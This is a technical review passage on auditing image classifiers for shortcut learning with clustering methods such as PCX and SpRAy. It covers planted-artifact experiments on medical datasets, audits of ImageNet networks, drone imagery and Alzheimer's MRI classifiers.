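| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 61.3 |
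| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 85.0 |

The Energy score is slightly better than PCX on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but worse than chance on CelebA and UrbanCars. A network that relies on the background can assign high confidence to an image that contains only background. Distances between activations work much better than Energy on these two-class datasets, though Mahalanobis distance loses this advantage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have many classes.

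SPROD's results suggest that separate prototypes for images with and without the shortcut are useful. These results don't transfer directly to PCX, which was not in the comparison. SPROD can use features from a pretrained network that has not learned the shortcut from the target dataset. When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for methods based on activations. An auditor usually has to examine a network that has already been trained this way.

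PCX would probably do worse the more the network relies on the shortcut. Suppose bird concepts normally have 70% of the relevance for "waterbird" and water has 30%. An empty lake that the network labels "waterbird" might have nearly all its relevance on water, which is far from the prototype. But if water normally has 95%, the empty lake would be close to the prototype. The outlier score would then miss the image, even though the network's heavier reliance on water makes an audit more important.

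OOD benchmarks also leave out the most common result of a shortcut, which is a correct answer for a bad reason. A photograph of a duck on a lake is in-distribution, even if the network recognises only the lake. If a detector flags the photograph, these benchmarks score it as a false alarm, although an auditor would want it flagged.

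## Experiments with planted shortcuts

To measure whether clustering exposes shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. They can plant a shortcut by adding an artifact to some training images of a single class. If the network learns to use the artifact, a good audit method should produce a cluster or prototype of images that contain it.

### Why researchers plant artifacts

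Without planted shortcuts, researchers don't know how many shortcuts a network has, so they can't count the ones an audit missed. It is also hard to prove that the network uses a suspicious feature. Suppose a prototype for melanoma, a skin cancer, shows lesions next to rulers. Doctors may be more likely to measure lesions that worry them, so the network could be responding to the lesions rather than the rulers. Researchers choose which images receive a planted artifact, and they can also add it to every test image. If accuracy then falls, the network was relying on the artifact.

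Planting also lets researchers vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with a coloured patch on some of the dog images in CIFAR-10. As the share of dogs with the patch grew, the network got worse at recognising dogs without the patch and ships with it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design, with a separate classifier for each planting rate from 0 to 100%.

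Researchers who plant a shortcut know which pixels they changed, but not which feature the network learned from them. For example, Pahde and colleagues planted a black circle resembling the edge of a microscope's field of view, and their networks responded only to the circle's border.

### Four medical datasets

Pahde and colleagues ran the most detailed test of PCX with planted shortcuts. They used three image datasets and one of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. They planted one artifact in each dataset and also looked for artifacts that were already there.

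| Dataset | Task | Planted artifact | Natural artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Black circle in 20% of melanomas | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Timestamp in 10% of "disease" images | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | Pacemakers |
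| PTB-XL, 21,837 ECGs | 23 heart conditions | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy | None labelled |

For the images, they fine-tuned a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the ECGs, they trained a one-dimensional ResNet. They compared each network's performance on clean test data and on the same data with the artifact added to every sample. A false positive is a case from another class that the network assigns to the class with the planted artifact. The image results are percentages for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT, in that order.

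| Artifact | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, artifact everywhere | False positives, clean | False positives, artifact everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 85 / 87 / 81 | 25 / 28 / 27 | 4 / 2 / 4 | 88 / 85 / 85 |
| Timestamp | 97 / 97 / 93 | 68 / 60 / 42 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 39 / 48 / 70 |
| Brightness | 83 / 81 / 80 | 52 / 42 / 25 | 7 / 9 / 12 | 58 / 73 / 97 |
| ECG signal | 96 | 94 | 0 | 43 |

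All ten networks learned the shortcut. The ECG network's accuracy hardly changed, probably because the artifact affects only one of 23 conditions, but its false positives for that condition rose from 0 to 43%. A serious shortcut in a single class can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy.

### What SpRAy and PCX found

Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to heatmaps of the input and to relevances inside the network, always within one class. Both versions separated the melanoma images with the black circle, which is in roughly the same place each time. The images with rulers formed an outlier cluster only when SpRAy used relevances from inside the ResNet-50. When it used input heatmaps, they were scattered among the other images, as we would expect for an object that changes position and angle.

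The study also tests PCX prototypes directly. The table compares them with SpRAy, with both methods using relevances from inside the network.

| Artifact | Network | SpRAy | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG signal | ResNet (1D) | Coherent cluster, but not an outlier | One prototype, covering half the test recordings |
| Black circle | ResNet-50 | Outlier cluster | One prototype |
| Timestamp | ResNet-50 | Outlier cluster | One prototype |
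| Timestamp | ViT | Not reported | No prototype |
| Brightness | VGG-16 | Outlier cluster | One prototype |
| Brightness | ViT | Clear cluster | One prototype |
| Insertion tube (natural) | VGG-16 | Coherent cluster, but not an outlier | One prototype, but no concept for the tube |
| Pacemaker (natural) | VGG-16 | Outlier cluster | No clear prototype |

PCX isolated the planted artifact in five of six cases. The ECG result is the most convincing, because the prototype's share of the recordings matched the 50% planting rate. Two channels that respond to the constant signal also had high relevance in that prototype.

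Pahde and colleagues conclude that brightness and the ECG signal are easier to find with PCX. For brightness, this is true compared with clustering the channels instead of the images, which produced no outlier, but SpRAy also separated the bright X-rays. PCX's prototype for these X-rays depended on two channels that were hard to interpret, so someone would have had to notice the brightness in the example images.

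The method clearly missed the timestamp in the ViT. Adding a timestamp to every test image cut the network's accuracy from 93% to 42%, but the prototypes showed only differences in clinically valid features. The layer did contain information about the timestamp, because a linear classifier trained on its activations could separate images with and without one with an AUC of 99%. The problem was therefore in the relevances or the clustering. One possible reason is that this layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and their size doesn't directly measure how much of a concept is present.

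The misses for natural artifacts are harder to judge. Pacemakers appeared in several prototypes, and one channel that seems to respond to pacemakers was relevant in most of those prototypes. PCX may have failed to separate a shortcut, or the network may have used pacemakers in much the same way across its strategies. Insertion tubes did get their own prototype, and all its example images contain a tube, but none of the concepts shown for it represents one. An auditor who read only the concepts would have missed the tubes.

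In all these tests, the researchers knew which artifact to look for. Someone who did not know this might have missed the brightness or taken the insertion tube for a normal part of the examination. The study reports no outlier scores from PCX, so it tests only prototype inspection.

### When a shortcut becomes typical

An outlier score becomes less useful as a shortcut becomes more common, and the ECG signal was in half of the recordings in its class. SpRAy put these recordings in a coherent group, but the group was not clearly separated from the rest.

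A short calculation shows how quickly a shortcut stops being an outlier. Suppose a share $p$ of a class contains the shortcut. Along the direction that separates the two groups, images without it have a mean of 0 and images with it have a mean of $\delta$, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole class has mean $p\delta$ and variance $1 + p(1-p)\delta^2$. The squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean to the centre of the shortcut group is

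$$\frac{(1-p)^2\,\delta^2}{1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2} \;<\; \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The limit on the right doesn't depend on $\delta$. However different the shortcut images are, they also stretch the Gaussian in their own direction, which makes them look less unusual. The squared distance can reach 99 for a shortcut in 1% of the class, but only 9 at 10% and 1 at 50%.

With 512 concepts, ordinary images have squared distances of about 512, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an extra 9 is barely noticeable. If the covariance is known exactly, the outlier score would separate shortcut images from the others with an AUC of at most about 99% when the shortcut is in 1% of the class, 58% at 10%, and 50% at 50%, which is no better than guessing. All the artifacts that Pahde and colleagues planted were common enough that this score would be nearly useless. The outlier clusters found with SpRAy at 10%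 and 20% don't contradict this, because they were separate groups on a two-dimensional map, not images with a low likelihood.

A mixture with several components can give a common shortcut its own prototype, which makes the shortcut easier for a person to find but even harder to detect with the score.

The opposite case is a shortcut that is rare in the reference data. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes classifiers that use both images and text, with shortcuts planted in handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Each prediction has a short profile of the contributions of the image, the text and their interaction. For the digits, a planted marker in the image raised the image's average contribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. An outlier score based on the 25 nearest reference profiles detected shortcut predictions with an AUC of 98.7% for the digits and 100% for the X-rays.

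However, the reference data contained only four examples of each type of shortcut, among 200 digits or 100 X-rays. At least 21 of the 25 neighbours therefore had to be examples without that shortcut, so a shortcut prediction was almost bound to look unusual. With 25 or more examples of the same shortcut, all of its neighbours could have been close. This test supports outlier scores for rare shortcuts, but only by analogy, since it uses neither concept relevances nor a mixture model.

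### When almost every image has the shortcut

If a shortcut is in nearly all images of a class, most or all of the prototypes will contain it, and the unusual images will be the ones without it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) tested a case like this in *Cluster Paths*. They put a red patch on pictures of cats and a blue patch on pictures of dogs with 90% probability, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. Its accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the usual patches and 54% when the patch colours were random.

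Their method runs k-means on the activations of several layers and describes each image by the sequence of clusters it falls into, called its path. They used four layers, with two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. Three paths covered nearly all of 10,000 images:

| Images on the path | Animals | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 4,526 dogs, 52 cats | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
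| 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 847 | 416 cats, 431 dogs | Mixed |

The two large paths match both the animals and the patch colours. Their size alone doesn't prove that the network used the patches, because a network that recognised animals properly would also have a path for dogs and a path for cats. The stronger evidence is that the animals on the wrong path mostly had the patch colour that matched that path. At least 50 of the 52 cats on the path for dogs had a blue patch, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the path for cats had a red one.

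The third path contains images with unusual patch colours, for which the network's rule doesn't work. An outlier detector would probably flag these images but not the thousands of predictions that relied on the patch.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also found the patch with simpler tools. Heatmaps for single images showed nearly all the attribution inside red and blue patches, and the nearest training images in each layer mostly had the same patch colour. Clustering may therefore reveal little more than a few explanations would when a shortcut is this dominant.

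This experiment applies to PCX only by analogy, because it clusters activations instead of relevances, uses k-means without covariance matrices, and mixes both classes. PCX fits each class separately, so about 90% of the images it clustered for "dog" would have had blue patches. Several prototypes might then have shown different kinds of dog, all with a blue patch, and the auditor would have had to notice what they had in common. Comparing these prototypes with those for "cat" would help.

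### Finding ten images among five hundred

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could label which images contain a shortcut in a harder setting, where data are scarce and the shortcut matches the class almost every time. Their method is closer to PCX than Cluster Paths is, because they clustered relevances from inside the network. But they used spectral clustering, so their results are still evidence about PCX only by analogy.

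They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on five two-class datasets:

- Squares contains artificial images of a small red square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling contains photographs of celebrities who are smiling or not. The shortcut is the opacity of a watermark.
- CelebA Blond contains blond and non-blond celebrities, with gender as the shortcut.
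- Camelyon17 contains tissue images with and without breast cancer. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of maturity, with the size of the follicle as a natural shortcut.

For the first four datasets, the researchers selected 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images, with 10 exceptions among the 500 images of each class. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in only half the images of one class, while the other class still has 10 exceptions.

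The networks relied heavily on the simplest shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, average accuracy over the four combinations of class and background was 51.1%, and accuracy on the worst combination was 1.8%.

The next table shows how well SpRAy found the exceptions, with the reported percentages converted to numbers of images. A dash means the researchers could not get usable labels.

| Dataset and class | True exceptions | Images SpRAy labelled as exceptions | Correctly labelled |
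|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, healthy | 10 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
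| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | 10 per rare group | – | – |

These numbers are probably better than an ordinary auditor would achieve. Automatic clustering of the spectral embedding almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also tried many settings while knowing what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

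### How small a group can be

The Squares results show that 10 images out of 500 can be enough, at least when the shortcut is simple and a person draws the cluster. The minimum size is different for each clustering method.

The minimum number of images that spectral clustering can separate as a group depends on the number of neighbours in the graph. With 10 neighbours per image, a group of 10 images is too small to form a separate component of the graph.

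For k-means, the limit depends on the group's share of the class. Suppose the algorithm has one more centre to place. It can put it on a rare group with share $f$ of the images, at distance $D$ from the others, or use it to split the ordinary images in half. If the ordinary images follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their most variable direction, giving the rare group its own centre reduces the total squared distance more only if

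$$f D^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{f}}.$$

For k-means to separate a group with half of the images, the group must be about 1.1 standard deviations from the rest. The required distance rises to 2.5 for a group with 10% of the images and to 5.6 for one with 2%, the share in Delzer and Bender's experiments. At shorter distances, k-means does better by splitting the large group. This fits Delzer and Bender's suspicion that the automatic methods failed because the group sizes were so different.

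This limit matters for PCX because its mixture starts from k-means centres. It might also help explain the missed timestamp in the ViT, where the images may have differed more in clinical content than they did because of the timestamp. Adding prototypes helps because each split leaves less variation among the ordinary images, so the next centre is more likely to go to a rare group.

No test of PCX with a planted shortcut has used such a small group. The smallest share in the medical experiments was 10%, which in a large class is hundreds of images. The tests therefore support using PCX to find common shortcuts, but they don't measure how well it finds rare ones.

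### Complex shortcuts

SpRAy can also separate large groups poorly. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy class had 250 images from each hospital, but only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two clusters were correctly placed. In the cancer class, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions. The colour cast is often subtle, and even large groups can overlap when they differ only slightly.

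The watermark in CelebA Smiling was a surprisingly hard case, given that SpRAy's best-known discovery was a copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, while every CelebA image had a watermark, with an opacity from 0 to 100%. The researchers counted it as opaque above 50%. Images at 49% and 51% have different watermark labels but look almost the same, and the network probably treats them alike, so there is no natural gap between the two groups for clustering to detect.

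Gender is complex in another way, because a network can infer it from beards, make-up, hairstyle and face shape. Two photographs of men may therefore have quite different relevances, and a group of only ten images may have no common pattern.

Some apparent failures may also describe the network correctly. On CelebA Blond, the maps often grouped photographs by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, they separated images with a black bar, which by chance occurred only in the healthy class. Delzer and Bender suggest that both features were correlated with the labels in their small samples. If the network used them, SpRAy found real shortcuts, but the test counted them as errors because the researchers had planted a different one. The networks for CelebA Blond also relied less on the intended shortcut, which weakens its pattern in the relevances. Their average group accuracies were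 73% and 76% before any correction.

The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than a late one. The other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers tested.

### Whether imperfect labels are still useful

Labels with errors can still help repair a network. Delzer and Bender gave both the true labels and SpRAy's labels to four methods that reduce a network's use of a known shortcut. On the five dataset versions where SpRAy's labels were usable, average group accuracy was 63.7% before correction. Averaged over the four methods, it rose to 74.3% with the true labels and 71.5% with SpRAy's. SpRAy's labels therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the true labels gave, but these averages exclude the four versions on which SpRAy failed.

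The results for individual methods varied a lot. One method reached 68.7% on the watermark data with true labels but only 57.0% with SpRAy's. On symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical, the same method did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8% against 79.6%). Much of this variation is probably noise, because each rare group had only two validation images. Classifying one more of them correctly raised the average group accuracy by 12.5 points and could change which version of the network the researchers selected.

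Automatic clustering worked better in *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). The paper applied spectral clustering to LRP heatmaps from a ResNet-50 and used the clusters as labels to retrain the network's last layer. The datasets included Waterbirds, CelebA and digits whose colour matched the class 99% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was higher than with true labels on Waterbirds, and at most 8 points lower on the other four datasets.

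Chakraborty and colleagues used larger datasets, so a group with a small share of the images could still contain many examples. They also measured accuracy after retraining, which may need only roughly correct labels. On every dataset, clustering heatmaps gave better results than GEORGE, a method that clusters activations. This agrees with the PCX benchmark, where relevances also did better than activations, although Chakraborty and colleagues used neither concept relevance vectors nor Gaussian mixtures.

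## What audits of existing models have found

Dreyer and colleagues knew what they were looking for in the experiments with planted shortcuts. They also applied PCX to the three pretrained ImageNet networks from their benchmark, which nobody had tampered with, and looked for prototypes that seemed out of place.

### Suspicious prototypes in ImageNet

These are the problems they describe. "Last" and "second-to-last" refer to convolutional layers in VGG-16 and to blocks of layers in the other two networks.

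| Problem | Class | What one or more prototypes show | Network and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | lacewing (an insect with net-like wings) | Leopard lacewing butterflies | VGG-16, last |
| Wrong labels | tiger cat | Tigers | ResNet-18, last |
| Wrong labels | passenger car (a railway carriage) | Buses and cars | VGG-16, last |
| Wrong labels | lynx | Blue lynx ragdolls, a breed of house cat | EfficientNet-B0, last |
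| Correlated object | white wolf | Fences | VGG-16, last |
| Correlated object | tennis ball | Dogs | VGG-16, second-to-last |
| Correlated object | carton, bucket | Cats | VGG-16, last |
| Watermark | carton | Chinese characters over the picture | VGG-16, last |
| Poor image quality | Windsor tie, red-breasted merganser (a duck) | Blur | VGG-16, last |
| Poor image quality | milk can | Blur | ResNet-18, last |
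| Poor image quality | pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | Soldiers with their heads outside the picture | ResNet-18, last |

The wrong labels are the easiest finding to confirm, because someone who knows the animals only has to look at the images nearest the prototype. That check doesn't show whether the labels harmed the network. To test for harm, an auditor could run the test photographs from ImageNet's "tiger" class through the ResNet-18 and count how many it classifies as "tiger cat". Dreyer and colleagues don't report such a count.

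Wrong labels are also so common in ImageNet that finding some is not very impressive. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 12.3% of the wildlife images don't belong to their class. The figure is 52% for "leaf beetle", mostly because the images show other beetles sitting on leaves. Only 2 of the 50 images checked for "black-footed ferret" were correct. If the ferret's training images are as bad, nearly every prototype will show the wrong animal and none will look out of place. PCX should help most when the wrong images are a distinctive minority, like the tigers among the cats.

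Testing whether the network relies on the correlated objects requires an experiment. For "white wolf", the auditor could edit the fences out of the photographs and measure how much the class score drops. Editing can disturb a picture in other ways, so a fair test would also remove something else of about the same size for comparison. The auditor could also add fences to photographs of white dogs and check whether the "white wolf" score rises more than other scores. For "tennis ball", the auditor could paint out the ball and leave the dog. If the network still predicts "tennis ball", it is relying on a shortcut.

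The headless soldiers in one prototype probably come from how the software prepares images. For this prototype, the network relies on the uniform, and a channel for dome-like shapes has almost no relevance. Dreyer and colleagues blame cropping during data augmentation, but the standard preparation would be enough to explain the missing heads. It scales the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps a central square 224 pixels wide. A portrait photograph with a 2:3 ratio becomes 256 by 384 pixels and loses its top 80 rows, about a fifth of its height, where a helmet is likely to be. Moving the square up and recomputing the vectors would test this.

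These examples show that prototypes can reveal real problems, but not how often they do, because Dreyer and colleagues chose which classes to present. They don't say how many of the 1,000 classes they inspected or how many odd-looking prototypes turned out to be harmless, and nobody tested the classes that looked fine. Pahde and colleagues planted the problems in their tests, so we can count the misses there. A comparable count for existing networks would require choosing classes at random and running the same removal tests on suspicious and unsuspicious prototypes.

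### The "carton" class from start to finish

Dreyer and colleagues examine the class "carton" in the VGG-16 in the most detail. They begin with a single prototype for the whole class, and its most characteristic concept is a grey Chinese watermark. The watermark is common enough to shape the typical prediction, so a search for outliers would not have found it.

The next step is to look at the training images that fit the prototype worst. Many of these images form a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map of the concept relevance vectors, and this cluster contains the cats sitting in cartons. The network gives these images high softmax probabilities for "carton", so an auditor who reviewed only low-confidence predictions would have missed them.

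When Dreyer and colleagues raise the number of prototypes to eight, the cats form a separate prototype, and the watermark is visible in the example images of another.

The watermark concept is less clear. One channel with high relevance in the eight-prototype version, number 328, seems to detect spider webs or other thin lines. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that either the watermark or the writing on the boxes triggers it. Only the writing would be a reasonable clue that the object is a carton, and the channel's relevance alone doesn't show which of the two it responds to. Pasting the watermark onto photographs that lack it, and editing it out of those that have it, would show whether the channel responds to the watermark.

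An auditor would need a different test for the cats. They could paint out the cat, leave the carton, and check whether the "carton" score falls more than it does when another object is painted out. Adding a cat to a photograph of an empty carton should raise the score if the network uses cats as evidence. It would also help to record the "bucket" score, since that class has a cat prototype too. If a cat raises both scores equally, it may help the network recognise containers in general but can't make it choose "carton" over "bucket".

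*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that SpRAy had already found the watermark in the same pretrained VGG-16. This part of the audit is therefore closer to a test of whether PCX could find a known fault, which it did.

### How many classes react to the watermark

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, ran the kind of test that the "carton" audit lacks. They took 998 ImageNet images and added seven random Chinese characters at a random position to a copy of each. They ran both versions through 20 pretrained networks, including a VGG-16, and measured how well each of the 1,000 class scores separated the marked images from the originals.

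The measure is an AUC. If a class score follows a bell curve of the same width for both sets of images, an AUC of 90% means the watermark shifts the score by about 1.8 standard deviations. That is a large shift, because the standard deviation comes from the differences between photographs of all sorts of objects.

Besides "carton", the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also reacted strongly to the watermark. In the GoogLeNet network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the characters. Some classes had lower scores when the watermark was present. Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to the ImageNet validation images lowered performance by 10.6% on average.

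As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with Latin letters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals, which had weaker effects. The classes these affected most were ones that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". This does not explain the strong effect of Chinese characters on "broom", because brooms do not naturally contain text.

Prototypes summarise the training images of one class, so if only a few broom photographs have a watermark, no prototype for "broom" will show one, even if the "broom" score rises whenever a watermark appears. A class-by-class audit could therefore miss most of the classes whose scores are affected by a shortcut. This doesn't give a miss rate for PCX, because nobody has run PCX on all these classes, and GoogLeNet was the worst case among the 20 networks.

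When a prototype looks suspicious, it is therefore sensible to insert the feature into images of every class, not only the one where it turned up. Bykov and colleagues also tried a repair, using a DenseNet-161 as a fixed feature extractor for a new classification task and ignoring the channels most sensitive to Chinese characters. Ignoring 0.5% of the channels greatly reduced the new classifier's reaction to the watermark, and ignoring up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

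### A blurred picture accepted as a tie

A VGG-16 labelled a blurred picture from the LSUN scenes "Windsor tie", and the outlier score failed to flag it. Two of the class's eight prototypes depend on blur, so Dreyer and colleagues could trace this failure to low-resolution training images by reading its explanation.

Another example shows how much the verdict depends on the class. The same type of network correctly recognised an ambulance in a very low-resolution photograph, but PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier. A blur concept had far more relevance than in the nearest of six ambulance prototypes, while a concept for the side of a bus with dark windows had too little. Because blur is unusual for ambulances but normal for ties, it led PCX to flag this correct prediction but not the earlier wrong one.

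The ImageNet benchmark doesn't show how often such failures happen, because "Windsor tie" is not among the 50 classes it covers.

An auditor could confirm that the network uses blur as evidence for a tie by taking sharp photographs that contain no tie, blurring them in steps, and recording the "Windsor tie" score at each step. Blurring removes detail that most classes depend on, so a steady rise in this score would be hard to explain any other way. The same test would work for "milk can" and "red-breasted merganser". A class with few blurred training images would serve as a control.

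### Cars and floods seen from a drone

Heydari and colleagues used drone footage of the flooded Ahr valley in Germany. They fitted prototypes for both of their networks, the YOLOv6 car detector and PIDNet, which marks flooded areas.

For the car detector, Heydari and colleagues fitted four prototypes to detections from 435 training images. The prototypes show white passenger cars, dark passenger cars, red ambulances and various kinds of blurry cars. They conclude that the network has developed four strategies, but they chose the number of prototypes. They also used a layer in the network's stem, its first stage of processing, where filters cover only a few pixels and mostly respond to colours and edges. It is therefore not surprising that the prototypes differ mainly by colour. A later layer might group the cars differently.

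The prototype with the blurry cars covers 11% of the training samples and has a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the mean vector of all cars, where −1 would mean that the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Almost every important concept that usually counts in favour of a car must therefore count against it here. This is much stranger than the underuse of common concepts that Heydari and colleagues describe. They interpret the prototype as a data quality problem and suggest warning the user when a new detection belongs to it.

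A simpler cause may be low confidence. Detectors of this type use a sigmoid to turn a raw score into a confidence, so a confidence below 50% corresponds to a negative raw score. If LRP starts from a negative score, the relevances add up to a negative number, apart from what the bias terms absorb. Blurry cars probably often get low confidence, and the change of sign could reverse the direction of the whole vector. If so, confidence alone would identify these detections, without clustering. The paper doesn't give the confidences for each prototype, but anyone with the network could check them. It would also help to count the false detections in each prototype, and to blur some sharp cars and see whether they move to this prototype.

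The researchers used 1,321 training images to fit ten prototypes in one of PIDNet's last layers. Three show long, narrow stretches of water, one shows a wide flooded plain, and one shows small floods at street level. Two others are less similar to the mean and may represent unusual floods. These groups look plausible, but the paper doesn't connect any of them to an error. Comparing how accurately PIDNet marks the water in each group would show whether the distinction matters in practice.

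In one validation image, YOLOv6 mistook a roof window for a white car, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. The concept that Heydari and colleagues call "white vehicle side windows" had much higher relevance in this detection than in the nearest prototype. This plausibly explains the mistake, since a roof window has glass like a white car's but lacks the car's other features.

One flagged mistake is weak evidence, however, because this detector makes many. Its F1 score for cars is 0.571. The F1 score is

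$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed cars. At 0.571, there are about 150 false detections and missed cars for every 100 correct detections. PCX can't flag a missed car, because there is no prediction to explain, but it could have scored every false detection in the 179 validation images. The share of these it flagged, next to the share of correct detections it flagged, would have given the two rates that a rescue team needs. With labelled images already available, this would not have taken much extra work.

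The auditor could test the explanation by setting the "side window" channel to zero. If the network then stops detecting the roof window as a car but still detects most real white cars, it was relying too heavily on that channel. Painting over the window would show little, because any detector should then stop detecting a car there.

### Brain scans

*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* applies the older method, SpRAy, to networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using R2* maps, MRI images whose values rise with the amount of iron in the grey matter. Patients often have more iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, so a good classifier could reasonably rely on that region.

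The study used 226 scans of patients and 226 of healthy people, and compared three ways of training the same network:

| Training | Accuracy | Heatmap clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-head images | 64.2% | Don't match the diagnosis |
| Images with everything outside the brain removed | 77.0% | Seem to reflect the outline and volume of the brain |
| Whole-head images, with a penalty for relevance outside the brain | 75.9% | Match the diagnosis fairly well after alignment |

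The last two networks have almost the same accuracy but seem to work differently. For the network trained with the penalty, one cluster contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia. Another contained mostly healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides. A third was mixed.

This is a good reason not to judge a medical classifier by accuracy alone, but it doesn't prove that the penalised network uses iron. The penalty forces relevance into the brain, so relevance appears there partly by design. Any classifier with 76% accuracy must also treat patients and healthy people differently in some way. A direct test would change only the R2* values in the basal ganglia and measure the output.

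The study also shows that aligning images before clustering can hide useful information, because alignment stretches every brain to the same shape. In the network trained on images of the brain alone, the clusters that seemed to reflect outline and volume merged after alignment. An auditor who clustered only the aligned heatmaps would have missed this clue, so it seems wise to cluster both the aligned and unaligned heatmaps.

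*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group, followed up the suspicion about the outline on a larger dataset of 1,980 ordinary MRI scans from ADNI, a widely used Alzheimer's database. Skull-stripping removes everything outside the brain, leaving a sharp edge around it. The researchers trained separate networks on scans with and without skull-stripping. They also made black-and-white versions of the scans by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and the rest black. With the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan shows little more than the brain's outline.

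They then tested the networks on scans from their own hospital. The thresholds are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter, and the other figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Images | Whole head, ADNI | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Whole head, hospital | Skull-stripped, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Black and white, 13.75% | about 63 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
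| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On ADNI, networks trained on black-and-white images showing little more than an outline did almost as well as those trained on the full skull-stripped scans (78.1% against 81.6%). The outline therefore contains enough information to nearly match the full-scan result. Retraining can't prove that the original network relied on the outline, because it produces a different network.

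The hospital scans provide stronger evidence that the network relied on the brain's outline. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 points on ADNI but by only 0.6 points at the hospital. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping also shifted the measured brain volumes of the hospital scans relative to those from ADNI. A network that relied on the outline would lose accuracy because of this shift. One could test the original network directly by moving the edge of the brain mask in or out by a millimetre and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

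The outline may not strictly be a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a marker, so the outline carries real medical information. But a network that fails when the mask changes slightly is unreliable either way.

Clustering played a small part in this result, and the main finding came from retraining and from new data. When Tinauer and colleagues clustered the heatmaps, only the network trained on whole-head images with the 41.25% threshold had clusters that matched the diagnosis. One of its clusters had relevance on the skull, which they call unexpected. A good removal test would be to blank out the skull and measure how many diagnoses change.

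### Other medical uses

These methods are becoming easier to apply to new fields. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source packages that compute relevances, run SpRAy or PCX over a whole dataset, and display the clusters in a web browser. The paper lists studies of tissue samples and of patients' gait among the software's uses. This list is evidence of interest in the tools, but not of how many faults they have found.

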